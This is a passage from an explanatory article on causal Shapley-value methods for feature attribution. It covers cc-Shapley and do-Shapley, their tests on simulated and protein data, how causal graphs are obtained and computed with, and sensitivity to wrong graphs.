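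cc-Shapley can, however, handle features that are informative only together, which a strict form of the statistical association property rules out. In the earlier example, $y = x_1 x_2$ and each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When both are 1, observing $x_1$ alone reveals nothing, but observing it after setting $x_2$ raises the expected outcome from 0 to 1. Each feature therefore gets half a point. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if the graph has no open path between it and the target. In this example both features have arrows into the target, so the rule doesn't apply to them, even though each is statistically independent of it.

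### Tests of cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and a target. In each, they measured the slope of the predicted target against one feature, $X_1$, with $X_1$ alone, with a second feature $X_2$ also observed, and with $X_2$ set. In systems where $X_2$ acted almost only as a collider between $X_1$ and the target, observing $X_2$ usually moved the slope far from its value with $X_1$ alone, while setting $X_2$ left it almost unchanged.

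They used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to learn the graphs from the data, rather than specifying them in advance. This worked, but the conditions were favourable because the systems were linear, had no hidden common causes and had the kind of noise the algorithm needs.

The second test was the diabetes simulation in which a high body mass index (BMI) gets a negative conventional Shapley value. The two blood measurements affect neither BMI nor diabetes, so setting them changes neither, and the cc-Shapley value of BMI equals the association between BMI alone and diabetes. For a BMI of 35, the simulation's formula gives a score of about +14 percentage points. BMI has no causes in this simulation, so the score is also its causal effect. The method also gives nonzero scores to the blood measurements, even though they have no effect on diabetes.

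A test of cc-Shapley on real data used measurements of signalling proteins in cells to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. The causal graph came from earlier research, with three proteins left out because their links were uncertain. On its own, a high level of the protein PKC goes with slightly more PKA. However, PKC's conventional Shapley values were mixed or negative, and many high values of another protein, P38, also got negative scores. Both proteins are connected to PKA through several colliders. With cc-Shapley, PKC kept its slightly positive relevance, and the scores generally stayed closer to each protein's separate association with PKA. The theory predicts this result if the graph is right, but nobody knows the correct scores for these data.

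### Where the graph comes from

The methods can give different scores for the same records if the analyst draws a different graph. The yield records, for example, fit worlds B and C equally well, so the analyst cannot tell from them whether the do-Shapley value of the pests should be −2 or 0.

Algorithms that learn graphs from data can only partly help. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses the PC algorithm, which tests which variables are independent, given which others, and looks for graphs that fit the results. Several graphs often fit. The algorithm can identify a collider, but it can't distinguish between X → M → Y, X ← M ← Y and X ← M → Y, where M is a common cause, because all three imply the same independences. *Causal SHAP* then multiplies each feature's Shapley terms by its share of the total estimated causal effect on the target. In the breakfast example, that share would be undefined, because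 the feature's effect and the total would both be zero.

Some algorithms can find the direction of an arrow by making assumptions about the noise. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed. Suppose $Y = X + e$, where $X$ and $e$ are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we predict $Y$ from $X$, the errors are equally spread out at every value of $X$. If we predict $X$ from $Y$, the spread of the errors depends on $Y$. When $Y = 1$, $X$ could be anything from 0 to 1, but when $Y$ is close to 2, $X$ must be close to 1. The errors are independent of the predictor only when we predict $Y$ from $X$, which suggests that $X$ is the cause. With normally distributed variables, the errors are independent of the predictor in both directions, so they don't indicate which variable is the cause.

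Frye and colleagues note that graph-learning methods vary greatly in performance, and that datasets with hundreds or thousands of features almost never come with a complete causal model. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that a valid graph often requires expert knowledge.

cc-Shapley assumes there are no hidden common causes, which its creators call an oversimplification in most cases. do-Shapley allows some, as long as the graph shows where they are and the observed data still determine every effect in the formula. If nobody recorded how ill patients were, the data do not determine the effect of the medicine that doctors give in higher doses to sicker patients. A correct graph would show that the medicine's score cannot be calculated without further assumptions or data.

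A causal graph needs variables with fixed meanings, which the pixels of ordinary photographs don't have. To check an image model for watermarks with cc-Shapley, one would first have to turn the pixels into variables such as "watermark present" and "animal". Martin and Haufe point to research on learning such variables from data, but they did not use it.

### Faster calculation

cc-Shapley requires two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context. For the seven proteins that makes about 900 models, and for 20 features it would be about 21 million, unless some models serve several combinations. Martin and Haufe did not study faster approximations.

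The original approach to do-Shapley derives a separate formula for the effect of setting each group of features, then trains models for the terms in each formula. Parafita and colleagues instead use one causal model. They specify the graph, train the model to reproduce the observed data, and use it to simulate any intervention. If the data and the graph determine an intervention's effect, a model that fits the data perfectly will simulate that effect correctly, even if its internal functions differ from the real ones.

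A causal graph can also reduce the number of calculations by showing which ones are equivalent. In the chain X → M → Y, setting both X and M has the same effect on Y as setting M alone. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate exact scores by evaluating only one group of features from each set of equivalent groups. In a chain of 20 features, only the set feature furthest along the chain matters, so 21 evaluations replace about a million. In the worst case, such as when every feature affects the outcome only directly, there is no saving.

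Witter and colleagues also prove that an analyst can check in advance whether the scores can be calculated. If the graph and the data determine the effect of setting each feature separately, they also determine the effect of setting any group of features, so a model with 20 features needs only 20 checks.

Witter and colleagues tested their method on 156 real datasets. Nobody knew the true graphs, so they learned a graph from each dataset and treated it as correct. The tests therefore measure how quickly and accurately the method calculates the scores for a given graph. They leave the effect of a wrong graph to future work. Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

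### Wrong and incomplete graphs

An analyst who is unsure which way an arrow points may do better to mark the relationship as unknown than to guess. *Use What You Know* (2026) tested this for causal foundation models, which are pretrained to estimate causal effects on new datasets and can take a partial graph as an input. The estimates got worse quickly as the share of arrows with the wrong direction grew, but only gradually when the researchers marked relationships as unknown instead. The test did not involve Shapley values, but do-Shapley depends on the same kind of estimates.

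Asymmetric scores can already leave some of the order open. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a weight for each feature that makes it more likely to come early or late, without ever breaking the known order. Analysts can vary one feature's weight and see how much the scores change. Lee and colleagues intended the weights mainly for differences in trust or risk, but the same check could be useful when the causal order is uncertain. In the census data, for example, an analyst may not know whether education comes before marital status. If the scores barely change as education moves from as early to as late as the known order allows, that uncertainty matters little for the scores. The check cannot reveal a hidden common cause, because it changes only the order in which the method observes the features.

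Another approach gives credit to the graph's arrows instead of to features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) proposes such a method and compares it with earlier ones, including one that scores an arrow by adding up the credit of all the paths through it. In the salary example, scoring arrows would show separately how much of education's effect runs through seniority. But this approach depends even more on the graph being complete, because an arrow missing from the graph gets no score.
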